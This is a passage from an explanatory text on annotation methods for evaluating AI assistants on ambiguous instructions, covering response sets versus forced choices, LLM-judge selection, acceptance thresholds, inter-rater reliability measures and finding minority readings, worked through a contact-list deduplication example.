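Acceptance shares are also more stable than choice shares when somebody edits the list of readings. Suppose the developer splits A into two nearly identical entries, one for the latest date and one for the latest date and time. A's eleven first choices might divide into six and five, which would make B the most common choice with seven. The acceptance shares would hardly change, because people could tick both versions of A. Forced choices give higher shares to readings that have no close competitor on the list, and which readings those are depends on who wrote the list.

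### What goes wrong when developers compare forced choices

An example from Guerdan and colleagues shows how an AI judge can match people's choices while disagreeing with their opinions. People and two AI judges answer a yes-or-no question about one item. Each judge's percentages come from repeated runs of the same model.

| | Accepts only yes | Accepts only no | Accepts both | If both, picks | Chooses yes / no | Accepts yes / no |
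|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | No | 40% / 60% | 50% / 60% |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | Yes | 40% / 60% | 40% / 100% |
| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | Yes | 50% / 50% | 50% / 60% |

Judge Z reproduces people's choices perfectly, although it accepts "no" every time and people accept it only 60% of the time. (The paper reports Judge Z's figure as 60% instead of 100%, apparently by mistake. The correct figure makes the contrast larger.) Judge W has exactly the same opinions as the people and looks worse only because it settles ties the other way, so a developer who compared choices would select Judge Z.

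Guerdan and colleagues then simulated 50 judges rating 100 items. They drew the response sets at random and modeled each judge as a copy of the human raters with more or less distortion. When people and judges settled ties in the same direction, or when every possible opinion had its own option, all the methods of comparing judges with people picked similarly good judges. When people leaned toward one answer and judges toward the other, selecting the judge that best matched the majority option often produced a poor one. Several judges could share the best score without being equally good.

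In the simulation, a better question also reduced the number of ratings needed. Developers who gave each opinion its own option selected as good a judge with one rating per item as they otherwise did with three. But selection was generally poor with only one to three ratings per item, whatever the developer compared, because so few answers capture little of the range of opinion.

Guerdan and colleagues ran a test on real data using 11 rating tasks from existing collections. The questions included whether a comment was toxic, whether a summary was fluent and whether one sentence followed from another. In an August 2025 draft, the judges were eight language models. Each model answered every item ten times when prompted for the single best option and ten times when prompted for all the options that could reasonably apply.

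The researchers selected judges by how well they agreed with people, then measured how well the selected judges decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property such as toxicity was. In the published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), which covers nine models, judges selected on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected on response sets. The first version, which covered five models and one collection of online comments, reported up to 34%. Both figures are the worst results found, not typical losses.

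The models settled ties very differently. On the fluency task, the chance that a model would also accept "fluent" after choosing "not fluent" ranged from about 10% to 53% across models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one measure of agreement with people's choices, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. On SNLI, the same judge ranked first on both agreement and the later task, so forced choices did no harm there. In an example in the code repository, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked only fourth when the developer compared forced choices.

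None of these results use real human response sets, because the existing collections contained only people's forced choices. The researchers instead assumed various rates at which people who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, based on the range they had seen in the models. The experiments therefore show how much damage hidden acceptance can do at a given rate, but not how common it is among people.

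The best method based on forced choices was nearly as good as response sets until the rate reached about 20% to 30%. The rate may be much higher for real ambiguities. Nearly all of AmbiEnt's workers, for example, accepted every true reading of an item. Ordinary instructions will have lower rates, but a reference set is most useful for ambiguous ones.

### Repairing data that contains only first choices

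A developer who already has forced choices can ask a smaller group both questions and use the answers to correct the rest. Let β be the probability that somebody who chose another reading would also accept the reading in question. If everyone accepts the reading they chose,

acceptance share = choice share + β · (1 − choice share)

Eight of the nineteen people who didn't choose C would accept it, so its β is 8/19, or about 42%. The formula gives 0.05 + 0.42 × 0.95 = 0.45, which matches the nine people in twenty who would accept C.

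In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, about 100 paired answers were enough to select judges almost as well as a full set of response sets would. However, they assumed that β was the same for every item in a task. This assumption may be tolerable for toxicity, where every comment has the same few options. It is much less plausible for instructions, because each instruction has its own readings, and a rate measured on a contact list doesn't establish the rate for a request to average film prices.

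β varies widely even within the contact list. It is 89% for A, 77% for B, 42% for C and zero for D. Averaged over all the readings that people didn't choose, it is 43%. If the developer used that average for every reading, C and D would both get an estimated acceptance share of 46%, and a threshold of 0.4 would accept a reading that deletes most of the address book. Asking for response sets on every instruction is safer for a reference set.

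When even that is impossible, the developer can still calculate a range for the true score. Guerdan and colleagues proposed two such ranges in 2024. Suppose an assistant gives the expected result on 70 of 100 instructions, and a check of a random sample suggests that about 40 of the 100 have more than one acceptable reading. All 30 apparent failures could be among those 40, so the true score could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. If the developer knows which 40 they are and finds that only 12 of the failures are among them, the range shrinks to between 70% and 82%.

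They suggest finding instructions with several readings by looking for items on which raters agree less. Forced choices are a weak guide here too, because if everyone slightly prefers A but would also accept B, the raters will agree completely and the instruction will look clear.

### Choosing the threshold

With a threshold of 0.5, the reference set for the contact list contains A and B, and with 0.4 it also contains C. The annotators' answers don't make either threshold correct, and Guerdan and colleagues treat the choice as a matter of policy. Civil Comments, a large collection of online comments rated for toxicity, used 0.5, and many people would choose it by habit because it sounds like a majority vote.

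A developer can do better than habit by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the cost of passing a result that a user would reject and *q* the cost of failing a result that a user would accept. If the acceptance share is a fair estimate of the chance that a user would accept the reading, passing it is the cheaper policy when the share is above

τ = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

If wrongly passing a reading is as bad as wrongly failing it, the threshold should be 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 implies that wrongly failing a reading is one and a half times as bad as wrongly passing it, and 0.8 implies that wrongly passing it is four times as bad. A team comparing drafts of an assistant might reasonably accept 0.4, but one whose assistant deletes records without a backup would want a much higher threshold. At 0.8, the contact list would still keep both A and B.

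The estimate in this formula is rough when the panel is small. If twenty people are a random sample of users and nine accept C, the true share could plausibly be from about 26% to 66% (a 95% confidence interval). Both thresholds fall well inside that range, so the developer can't tell from this survey whether C belongs in the set under either rule. The range for B is about 64% to 95%, well above both thresholds. The developer should recruit more annotators for readings like C but doesn't need more for B.

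The exact wording of the rule also matters when panels are small. Guerdan and colleagues' formula admits a reading whose share is *at least* τ, while the code repository describes the rule as *more than* τ. If one more person had accepted C, its share would have been ten out of twenty, which passes under the formula but fails under the repository's rule.

The developer should settle all this before seeing what the assistant did. Suppose the assistant merges Ana Ruiz's rows and the developer then has to choose between 0.4 and 0.5. Choosing the threshold now amounts to deciding whether the assistant passes, and a developer who is proud of the assistant will find good reasons for 0.4. People overestimate how many others share their reading, so a developer who likes C may sincerely feel that a rule excluding it must be too strict.

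Anyone unsure which threshold to use can choose several in advance and report the result for each. In part of their simulations, Guerdan and colleagues averaged over thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. At those thresholds, an assistant that followed A or B would pass all three times, one that followed C would pass only at 0.3, and one that followed D would always fail. Readers learn more from these results than from a single pass mark, and the developer can't adjust the threshold afterward.

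### Annotators who accept too much

Response sets have a weakness that forced choices don't, which is that an annotator can tick everything. Let *ℓ* be the proportion of annotators who do this and *a* the acceptance share among the rest. The share that the developer observes is

*ℓ* + (1 − *ℓ*) · *a*

If 40% of careful annotators accept a reading, it will reach a threshold of 0.5 once one annotator in six ticks every box. Hiring more people from the same source doesn't help, because the proportion who tick every box stays the same.

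Guerdan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of rater error. Mistakes that were equally likely to add or remove an option had little effect on thresholded results, even when 40% or more of the reported sets contained a mistake, but mistakes that mostly favoured one option distorted the results considerably. Leniency is a mistake of the second kind because it only adds readings.

According to the code repository, hastily collected response sets are still good enough for ranking AI judges. They may not be good enough for building a reference set. Lenient annotators may leave the ranking unchanged, because all the systems are compared with the same human answers, but still put a bad reading on the list. The repository recommends attention checks wherever the absolute score matters. On the concern that people will always select several options, it notes that forcing a choice only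 hides their uncertainty. That is true, but if everyone selects every option, all the acceptance shares are 100% and no threshold can separate the readings.

Only one of the twenty people in the contact-list survey ticked D, so at most one can have ticked every box, and C's nine acceptances can't have come from indiscriminate ticking. They could still come from milder leniency, such as AmbiEnt's workers showed toward the distractors.

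D would also ruin the address book, so annotators might reject it without thinking much about the words. The developer could test them better by adding a harmless decoy, such as a reading in which the assistant keeps both of Ana Ruiz's rows and highlights the newer one. This loses no data, but it clearly contradicts the instruction to remove duplicates. If the people who accepted C also accept the decoy, they are probably approving whatever seems safe, and their support for C is weak evidence of what "keep the latest" can mean.

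## What inter-rater reliability says about a set of readings

Researchers who publish labels from several annotators usually report *inter-rater reliability*, which measures how much the annotators agree beyond chance. For a set of readings, this figure depends on which question the annotators answered, and even on how many bad readings the developer put on the list. A low figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean the data is bad, though many people take it that way.

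### Observed agreement, chance agreement, kappa and alpha

*Observed agreement* is the proportion of pairs of annotators who give an item the same label. If *c* annotators label every item, and *n*ᵢₖ of them give item *i* the label *k*, agreement on that item is

*A*ᵢ = Σₖ *n*ᵢₖ(*n*ᵢₖ − 1) / (*c*(*c* − 1))

and observed agreement, *A*ₒ, is the average over all items.

Some agreement would occur even if nobody paid attention. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes a search for passages about renamed genes, which made up about 200 of 19,000 words. Two annotators who marked 200 entirely different words each would still agree about 98% of the text. *Chance agreement*, *A*ₑ, is what one would expect from people who gave out labels at random but in the same overall proportions. If *p*ₖ is the share of all labels that are *k*, then

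*A*ₑ = Σₖ *p*ₖ²

*Fleiss's kappa* is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that was possible:

κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

*Krippendorff's alpha* uses observed and expected disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Alpha can handle missing answers, and researchers can set the distance between each pair of labels so that some disagreements count more than others. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) shows that alpha and Fleiss's kappa are nearly identical when all labels are equally far apart.

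### The contact list, calculated both ways

Of the 20 annotators, 11 made A their first choice, 7 chose B, and one each chose C and D. Twenty annotators form 190 pairs, of which 55 agreed on A and 21 on B. Two annotators picked at random therefore had a 40% chance (76 of 190) of having the same first choice.

For the response sets, the developer can treat each of the four readings as an item and "accept" and "reject" as the labels.

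| Reading | Accept | Reject | Agreeing pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (most recently updated row) | 19 | 1 | 171 | 0.90 |
| B (lowest row) | 17 | 3 | 139 | 0.73 |
| C (merged row) | 9 | 11 | 91 | 0.48 |
| D (only the newest contact) | 1 | 19 | 171 | 0.90 |

Mean agreement is 0.75. The annotators accepted a reading in 46 of 80 judgments, or 57.5%, so chance agreement is 0.575² + 0.425² = 0.51. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.49, and alpha is 0.50.

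The 40% and the 75% aren't directly comparable, because people who pick at random agree more often when they have fewer options. The developer also can't correct the 40% for chance using this one instruction, because kappa for a single item always equals −1/(*c* − 1), here −0.05, unless everyone makes the same choice.

Most of the split is between annotators who prefer A and annotators who prefer B, and at least sixteen of the twenty accept both. Someone who saw only the 40% could miss this and conclude that the annotators can't agree on what the instruction means. Annotators can agree little about which reading to choose and still agree fairly well about which readings are acceptable. Only agreement about acceptability bears on the quality of a reference set, because the set lists the acceptable readings without ranking them.

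Even then, agreement doesn't show which readings belong in the set. A and D have the same agreement, 0.90, although nineteen people accept A and nineteen reject D. To decide which readings to include, the developer needs the share of people who accept each one.

### Why kappa depends on the list of candidates

The figure of 0.49 depends heavily on D. The same twenty people, with the same opinions, might have produced a different figure if they had judged a shorter or longer list.

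| Readings on the list | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.82 | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| A, B and C | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| All four, plus an absurd reading that everyone rejects | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With only A and B on the list, people agree 82% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero. This can happen when nearly all answers fall in one category. Here, nine answers in ten are "accept", so people who accepted readings at random at that rate would agree about as often. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) reports an extreme case, a rarely used tag on which two annotators agreed for 98.99% of items but kappa was nearly zero.

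Artstein and Poesio defend this behaviour. They show that when one category is rare, kappa is roughly how often one annotator puts an item in that category when the other has put it there. They define reliability as the ability to tell categories apart, and a list containing only good readings gives annotators almost nothing to tell apart. So a kappa near zero for A and B doesn't mean that either reading is doubtful.

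Adding absurd readings has the opposite effect. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives the example of the drawing that looks like both a rabbit and a duck. People may dispute which animals are present, but they will all agree that there is no horse, so every irrelevant animal on the form raises observed agreement. In the contact-list calculation, absurd readings raise kappa as well. A developer could therefore improve the published figure by adding more absurd readings, even if the annotators agreed no better about C.

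Another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and usually stays higher when the answers are lopsided. For A and B alone it is 0.78. But Menzner and Leidner point out that AC1 can be positive even when annotators answer independently at random from the same lopsided proportions. The answers for A and B agree no more often than such random answers would. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting it with the observed agreement and how often annotators used each label. For a reference set, the developer should also fix the list of candidates in advance and publish it.

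### Comparing whole response sets with MASI

Instead of comparing one reading at a time, the developer can compare whole response sets. MASI (Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items), a measure that Passonneau (2006) discusses in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, gives partial credit when two sets overlap. For sets *P* and *Q*,

MASI(*P*, *Q*) = *J* · *M*

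where *J* is the number of options in both sets divided by the number in either. As *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) sets out, *M* is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has something the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. The distance used in alpha is 1 − MASI.

Suppose there are four possible readings, A to D, and one annotator accepts A and B while another accepts A, B and C. Then *J* and *M* are both 2/3, so MASI is 4/9 and the distance is 0.56. If *J* alone measured the overlap, the distance would be 0.33. If each accept-or-reject decision were counted separately, it would be 0.25, because the annotators differ on one reading in four. An all-or-nothing comparison would make it 1. Artstein and Poesio warn that the choice of distance measure changes alpha for the same data, which makes its value hard to interpret.

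*Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) used MASI on a task structured much like a response set. Annotators linked phrases in car adverts to features from the manufacturer's catalogue, and could choose several from about 16 candidates. Two annotators made exactly the same choice only 52.5% of the time, and alpha with MASI was 0.556. But they rarely had outright conflicts over which feature a phrase meant. In 53 of the 56 pairs that differed, one annotator had linked features that the other had left out.

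MASI is less suitable when each instruction has its own readings. Alpha estimates expected disagreement by comparing answers from across the whole dataset, and a reading of the contact-list instruction has nothing in common with a reading of a request about film prices. Nearly all those comparisons would give the maximum distance of 1, so alpha would hardly correct for chance. If alpha were computed on a single instruction, it would be exactly zero unless all the sets were identical. Accept-or-reject judgments avoid this because "accept" means the same thing for every instruction.

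### What a low coefficient can mean

Inter-rater reliability can be low because a text has several acceptable readings, as it was for AmbiEnt's ambiguous sentences before they were rewritten to have one meaning. It can also be low because of poor guidelines, careless annotation, or both.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes a project with both problems. Three annotators looked for enthymemes, which are arguments that leave something unstated. In the first round alpha was 0.018, hardly better than chance. The researchers then had the annotators write out the premises and conclusion of each argument, and later limited the task to controversial content. Alpha reached 0.454 by the third round, though the narrower content may explain part of the increase. A later review found that one annotator's work was uneven in every round, and the researchers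 left that person out of the final campaign.

Blank answers can also look like disagreement. One dataset in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* used passages from *The Old Man and the Sea*, and alpha for individual emotions ranged from 0.09 to 0.28. One of the three annotators had named an emotion for only 184 of the 1,677 passages. An empty field may mean that the annotator saw no emotion or skipped the passage. An unticked box for a reading is ambiguous in the same way, so it is safer to make annotators click "accept" or "reject" for each reading.

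To find the cause, the developer can first calculate agreement separately for each reading. In the contact-list survey, the annotators agree well about A and D but split over C. Careless clicking would have lowered agreement on all four readings, so the low agreement on C probably comes from either a real dispute about merging or unclear guidelines. The annotators' written reasons can help the developer tell which.

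The next step is to calculate agreement for different groups of annotators. Artstein gives an example with five judges in which alpha was 0.708 for the whole group but ranged from 0.593 to 0.801 for pairs. One judge, E, disagreed with the others more than they disagreed among themselves. Artstein rightly says that this makes E worth investigating but doesn't make E a worse judge. When Ventirozos and colleagues found two annotators with very low agreement, they read every affected record before removing anyone. One record linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel.

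If the guidelines seem to be at fault, the developer can rewrite them and test them on new instructions. Deleting unpopular answers would raise alpha whether or not those answers were wrong, as in VariErr, so an increase achieved this way proves little.

### What a high coefficient can't show

Annotators can agree because they share a mistake. Artstein and Poesio compare them to two witnesses who have the same prejudice and are both wrong. Agreement is evidence of *reliability*, which means that similar people following the same guidelines would probably give similar answers. It isn't enough to establish *validity*, which here means that the accepted readings are reasonable.

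A uniform pool of annotators makes shared mistakes more likely. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely while overlooking other viewpoints. In a study that Artstein describes, people with medical training took phrases such as "possible early pneumonia" in medical records to express a greater likelihood than lay people did. Doctors write these records for other doctors, so a panel of lay people could also agree closely on a reading the writer didn't intend.

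Working conditions also affect agreement. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* reports a kappa of 0.98 for 901 tweets that all the annotators labelled within a minute of one another. For tweets with more than a day between the first and last label, kappa was 33 points lower. The paper links the long gaps to academic pressure on the annotators. But people who label the same tweet within a minute may be sitting together and talking, in which case their labels would not be independent.

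Small panels can also make agreement look higher than it is. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) explains that agreement tends to fall as annotators are added, because a few people often don't cover the full range of answers. No coefficient can reveal that the list is missing a question, such as whether "A. Ruiz" is a duplicate of "Ana Ruiz".

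Someone therefore has to inspect the readings themselves. Of the papers Klie and colleagues reviewed that used human annotation, about half measured agreement, but only 18% estimated an error rate by inspecting the data.

### Conventional cut-offs

Two scales are especially common. Landis and Koch (1977) called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Krippendorff treated an alpha of 0.8 as reliable and allowed only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. The contact list's 0.49 is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale but too low for even tentative conclusions on Krippendorff's.

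Klie and colleagues point out that neither scale has a theoretical basis. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff was very cautious in 1980 about the lower limit of 0.67, but language researchers adopted it widely after an influential 1996 paper. Krippendorff later described even 0.8 as a low standard. *A framework for annotating and modelling intentions behind metaphor use* (2024), which reports an alpha of 0.77 with MASI, treats 0.7 as a better goal for complex questions of meaning. Passonneau argues that the level of agreement needed depends on what the data are for, which seems the most sensible view.

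The usual purpose differs from the developer's here. Researchers often have several people label a sample and, if agreement is high enough, let one person label the rest, so they need to know how far they can trust a single annotator. A reference set uses acceptance shares from the whole panel, which are steadier than one person's answers. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate the reliability of an average, gives

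*c* · κ / (1 + (*c* − 1) · κ)

For twenty annotators and a kappa of 0.49, the result is about 0.95, so another panel of twenty would probably rank the four readings by acceptability in much the same order.

A high overall figure still doesn't settle whether C belongs in the set, because it doesn't narrow the wide range of plausible values for C's acceptance share. A coefficient for a whole dataset is even less informative about one instruction. In Artstein's example, four people rated how coherent a computer character's replies were. Alpha was 0.786 overall, but only 0.097 for replies in which the character evaded the question, which made up about half the data. The raters agreed well on the direct answers (alpha 0.794), most of which got either the top or the bottom score, and they generally gave the evasive replies low scores. Pooling the two kinds produced a high figure even though the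 raters agreed poorly on which evasive replies were better. Pooling can create high agreement even where neither group has any. Two people who can't tell a heavy elephant from a light one, or a heavy mouse from a light one, will agree almost perfectly about weight if the dataset contains both animals.

A test collection with many obvious instructions and a few ambiguous ones could have the same problem. The developer should at least calculate the coefficient separately for the ambiguous instructions.

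### What a developer should report

The main coefficient should be the reliability of acceptance across all the test instructions, reported with observed agreement and a confidence interval. The interval matters because these estimates are often rough. For example, Ventirozos and colleagues report a kappa of 0.641 for pairs of people, with a 95% interval of 0.549 to 0.725.

For each instruction, the report should then give the number of annotators and the acceptance share of every reading. If C's share is 45%, readers can see that it is a doubtful case, whatever the coefficient for the collection. A yes-or-no question can't show whether people are divided over C or merely lukewarm, but a graded one can. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an *opposition index* for such scales:

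2 · min(*P*_low, *P*_high) · (1 − *P*_mid)

The three quantities are the shares of ratings at the bottom, top and middle of the scale. If ten annotators called C clearly acceptable and ten clearly unacceptable, the index would be 1. If all twenty called it borderline, the index would be 0. A divided panel is a reason to look for two groups of users, while mostly borderline ratings suggest that everybody finds the reading strained.

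The developer should also report how consistent each annotator's answers are over time. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measures this for sets of labels by applying alpha to each person's earlier and later answers on the same texts. Repeated answers help to separate stable views from slips. If annotators agree with their own earlier answers much more than with one another, a low coefficient between annotators probably reflects lasting differences in their views.

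An annotator's self-agreement can differ between parts of one task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. An annotator might likewise identify the same two readings of "latest" each time but change their mind about which are acceptable.

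Annotators' readings can also shift together over time. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts, and their new scores matched each other more closely than they matched either annotator's old scores. Their shared understanding of the scale had probably changed between rounds. If so, the earlier and later scores shouldn't go into one dataset without a check.

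In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a project on medieval Latin, the only annotator repeated over 99% of earlier decisions on recurring phrases. The paper notes that this high self-agreement doesn't show that a second annotator would have made the same decisions, and that repeated phrases are the easiest place to be consistent.

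## Minority readings: finding them and deciding whether they count

The twenty annotators in the contact-list survey could choose only among four prewritten readings. To find readings that nobody on the team has thought of, a developer has to ask people what the instruction means before showing them a list. Common readings turn up quickly this way, but a *minority reading*, one that few annotators choose first, may not turn up at all. If it does, the developer still has to decide whether it belongs in the reference set.

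### How many people it takes to find a rare reading

Suppose a share *p* of users would give a certain reading when asked. A randomly chosen annotator fails to give it with probability 1 − *p*, so a panel of *n* annotators misses it altogether with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding the reading, the developer needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) annotators, rounded up.

| Share of people who hold the reading | Chance that 20 annotators miss it | Annotators needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
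|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

A sample of 20 people will almost certainly include someone who holds a reading shared by a fifth of users, but it will miss a 5% reading more than one time in three. Finding several rare readings takes more people than finding one. If an instruction had five separate 5% readings, 59 people would find all five only about 78% of the time.

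The formula also assumes that the annotators are a random sample of the users, which an all-American panel judging "Cheesehead" might not be. Recruiting from the right group can greatly reduce the number of annotators needed. Suppose a tenth of users belong to some group, and half of that group hold a reading that nobody else does. Only 5% of all users hold the reading, so it takes 59 randomly chosen people to have a 95% chance of finding it, but five people from the group would have a 97% chance.

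One annotator is enough at this stage, because the developer can then show the new reading to everybody else.

### Estimating what the panel has missed

The developer can't look up *p* for a reading that nobody has mentioned. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gets around this by counting the readings that exactly one person gave. If there are Φ₁ of these among *n* annotators, the estimated chance that the next annotator will give a reading nobody has given yet is

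Φ₁ / *n*

We can see why by picking one of the *n* annotators at random and treating that person as the newcomer. Their reading is new to the rest only if nobody else gave it, and Φ₁ of the *n* annotators gave a reading that nobody else did.

Suppose the twenty annotators had described the contact-list instruction in their own words and their answers had fallen into the same groups as before: A (the most recently updated row), B (the lowest row), C (the merged row) and D (only the newest contact). C and D each occur once, so the estimated chance that another annotator would give a new answer is 2/20, or 10%. Once the person who gave D withdraws it as a slip, 19 answers remain and only C occurs once, so the estimate falls to 1/19, or about 5%. On average, ten more annotators would add roughly one new answer at 10% and half of one at 5%.

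The estimate gives the share of people whose readings are missing, not the number of missing readings. The missing 5% could all hold the same reading or be split evenly among five. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the answers. If "latest date" and "latest date and time" count as separate readings, more readings will occur only once and the estimate will rise.

A single slip doubled the estimate here, which is typical of small samples. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) call such estimates fragile and propose a correction that pulls them toward 50% when they rest on little evidence. In their example, a language model gave 15 answers when asked which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. Saudi Arabia came up eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each, so the Good–Turing estimate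 is 3/15, or 20%. The correction raises it to 20.4%, slightly closer to the 21% they take as the true value.

With the settings in the paper, the correction would raise the contact list's 10% to 10.5% at most, while asking the person who answered D about it lowers the figure to 5%. For a panel this small, checking the rare answers is a better use of time than refining the formula.

### What recent studies say about the number of annotators

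Two studies from 2026 give advice on panel size that at first seems to conflict. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, recommend no more than about 20 annotators per item. They measured *polarization*, the degree to which a set of ratings forms two separate peaks instead of one. They repeatedly drew panels of different sizes from existing ratings of toxic or unsafe text and recorded how much the polarization score varied between panels. The variation shrank as panels grew, but only marginally beyond 20 people, and some remained however large the panel was. The evidence on large panels comes almost entirely from one pair of related datasets, known as DICES, because the other two datasets have only five or six raters for most comments. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos acknowledge that they can't tell whether the result applies elsewhere.

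Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found a need for larger panels in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They simulated two AI models, one that answered like the human raters and one whose answers were the same except for some random changes, and asked how many ratings a developer needs to tell them apart. On 350 DICES conversations, with a score that compares the full distribution of ratings, the best number of raters per conversation was 40 when the simulation drew new raters for every conversation. It rose to 100, the largest number they tried, when the same raters judged all the conversations. For a collection of toxic comments, the best number rose from 9 to 20 when the simulation kept together each batch of comments that the same people had rated.

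The number rises because people have habits. A strict rater is strict about every conversation, so their ratings all lean the same way, and only adding more raters, not more conversations, cancels the lean. The best number also depends on how the models are scored. When models in the simulation were scored only on whether they matched the most common label, one rater per toxic comment was enough.

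A developer can't use either figure to work out how many people it takes to list the readings of an instruction. Both studies estimate how ratings are spread over options fixed in advance, and a rare option hardly affects that estimate. If a developer goes from 20 annotators to 40, the standard error for a reading that half the users hold falls from 11 percentage points to 8, which may not be worth the money. But the chance of missing a 5% reading falls from 36% to 13%. Missing that reading would barely change the estimated spread, but it would be absent from the reference set, and the developer would then fail any assistant that chose it.

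### Can language models supply the missing readings?

Asking a language model is far cheaper than recruiting 59 people. But giving the model the same instruction many times and counting the different things it does works badly, because a model often makes the same choice every time.

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested three models on short programming tasks that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They counted two programs as the same reading if they gave the same output on every test input. When a model wrote ten programs for each task in the MBPP collection, all ten behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of rewriting. With 25 programs per task, the range was 24% to 62%.

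One of the original MBPP tasks already had this problem. It asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, while the tests expected the largest whole number.

Richter and Papadakis use the missed-reading formula to calculate that a developer would need about 300 programs per task to be 95% confident that the model produces other readings less than 1% of the time. For 378 tasks, that would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, the result would describe which readings the model produces, not what users mean. Half of all users could hold a reading that the model never produces.

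Saparina and Lapata found similar results. They gave a small model ambiguous database questions ten times each without mentioning ambiguity, and the ten answers together never covered all the readings of any question. On a second dataset, where people ask follow-up questions about a passage, ten separate answers covered all the readings for 19% of the ambiguous questions. Asking the same model once for a list of possible answers covered them all for 36%. When a model writes a list, it can use the answers already there to produce a different one, which it can't do when it generates each answer separately.

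The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant probably makes the problem worse. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) had models translate ambiguous Chinese phrases into English 50 times each. One phrase can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The raw version of Qwen3-8B gave the first meaning 36% of the time and the second 46%, while the assistant version gave the first every time. The assistant version of the larger Qwen3-14B gave the second every time. One translation from each assistant would therefore reveal both readings, which 50 from either alone did not. A developer who wants a variety of readings may find a few different models more useful than many answers from one.

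Asking a model directly for possible readings works better than comparing its answers under each reading. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, had models list possible clarifications of a question, merged those that meant the same thing, and measured ambiguity by the variety that remained. Earlier methods also had the model answer each clarified question and compared the answers. Those answers can mislead, because a model that doesn't know the facts may make the same guess under two different readings. The direct method ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one 63.3% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the best answer-based method and 50% for guessing. It also needed much less computation. It is still not a reliable detector of ambiguity, and Nahum and colleagues warn that a model may miss readings or invent false ones.

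Models can also generate a good reading and then reject it. Mo and colleagues describe a phrase that can mean "all the damaged machinery" or "completely damaged machinery". Qwen3-32B wrote out both meanings, rated the first as more natural, and labeled the phrase unambiguous. A developer should therefore collect every reading that a model generates before its answer and ignore its rating of which one is right.

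All these models have successors by now, and newer ones may list readings more completely. People still have to judge whether the words can mean what a model proposes, and a longer list gives more bad readings a chance to pass by luck. Suppose a model adds ten bad readings, each of which 30% of users would accept. If at least half of twenty annotators must accept a reading for it to pass, each bad reading has about a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 39%. The developer can prevent most of these errors by showing the readings that pass to a second panel.

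### Five rules for readings with little support

After finding a rare reading, the developer needs a rule for keeping or dropping it. C and D make a good test, because D was a slip and C may be a real reading. One of the rules below also needs predictions, so suppose each annotator guessed how the first choices would divide. The average guesses were 62% for A, 29% for B, 8% for C and 1% for D.

| Rule for keeping a reading | C | D |
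|---|---|---|
| At least two of the twenty choose it first | Drop | Drop |
| At least half accept it | Drop, by one vote | Drop |
| The person who chose it still endorses it after explaining it | Keep | Drop |
| Its supporters mostly belong to one identifiable group | Can't tell from one first choice | Can't tell from one first choice |
| More people choose it than the annotators predicted | Drop | Keep |

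#### Counting first choices

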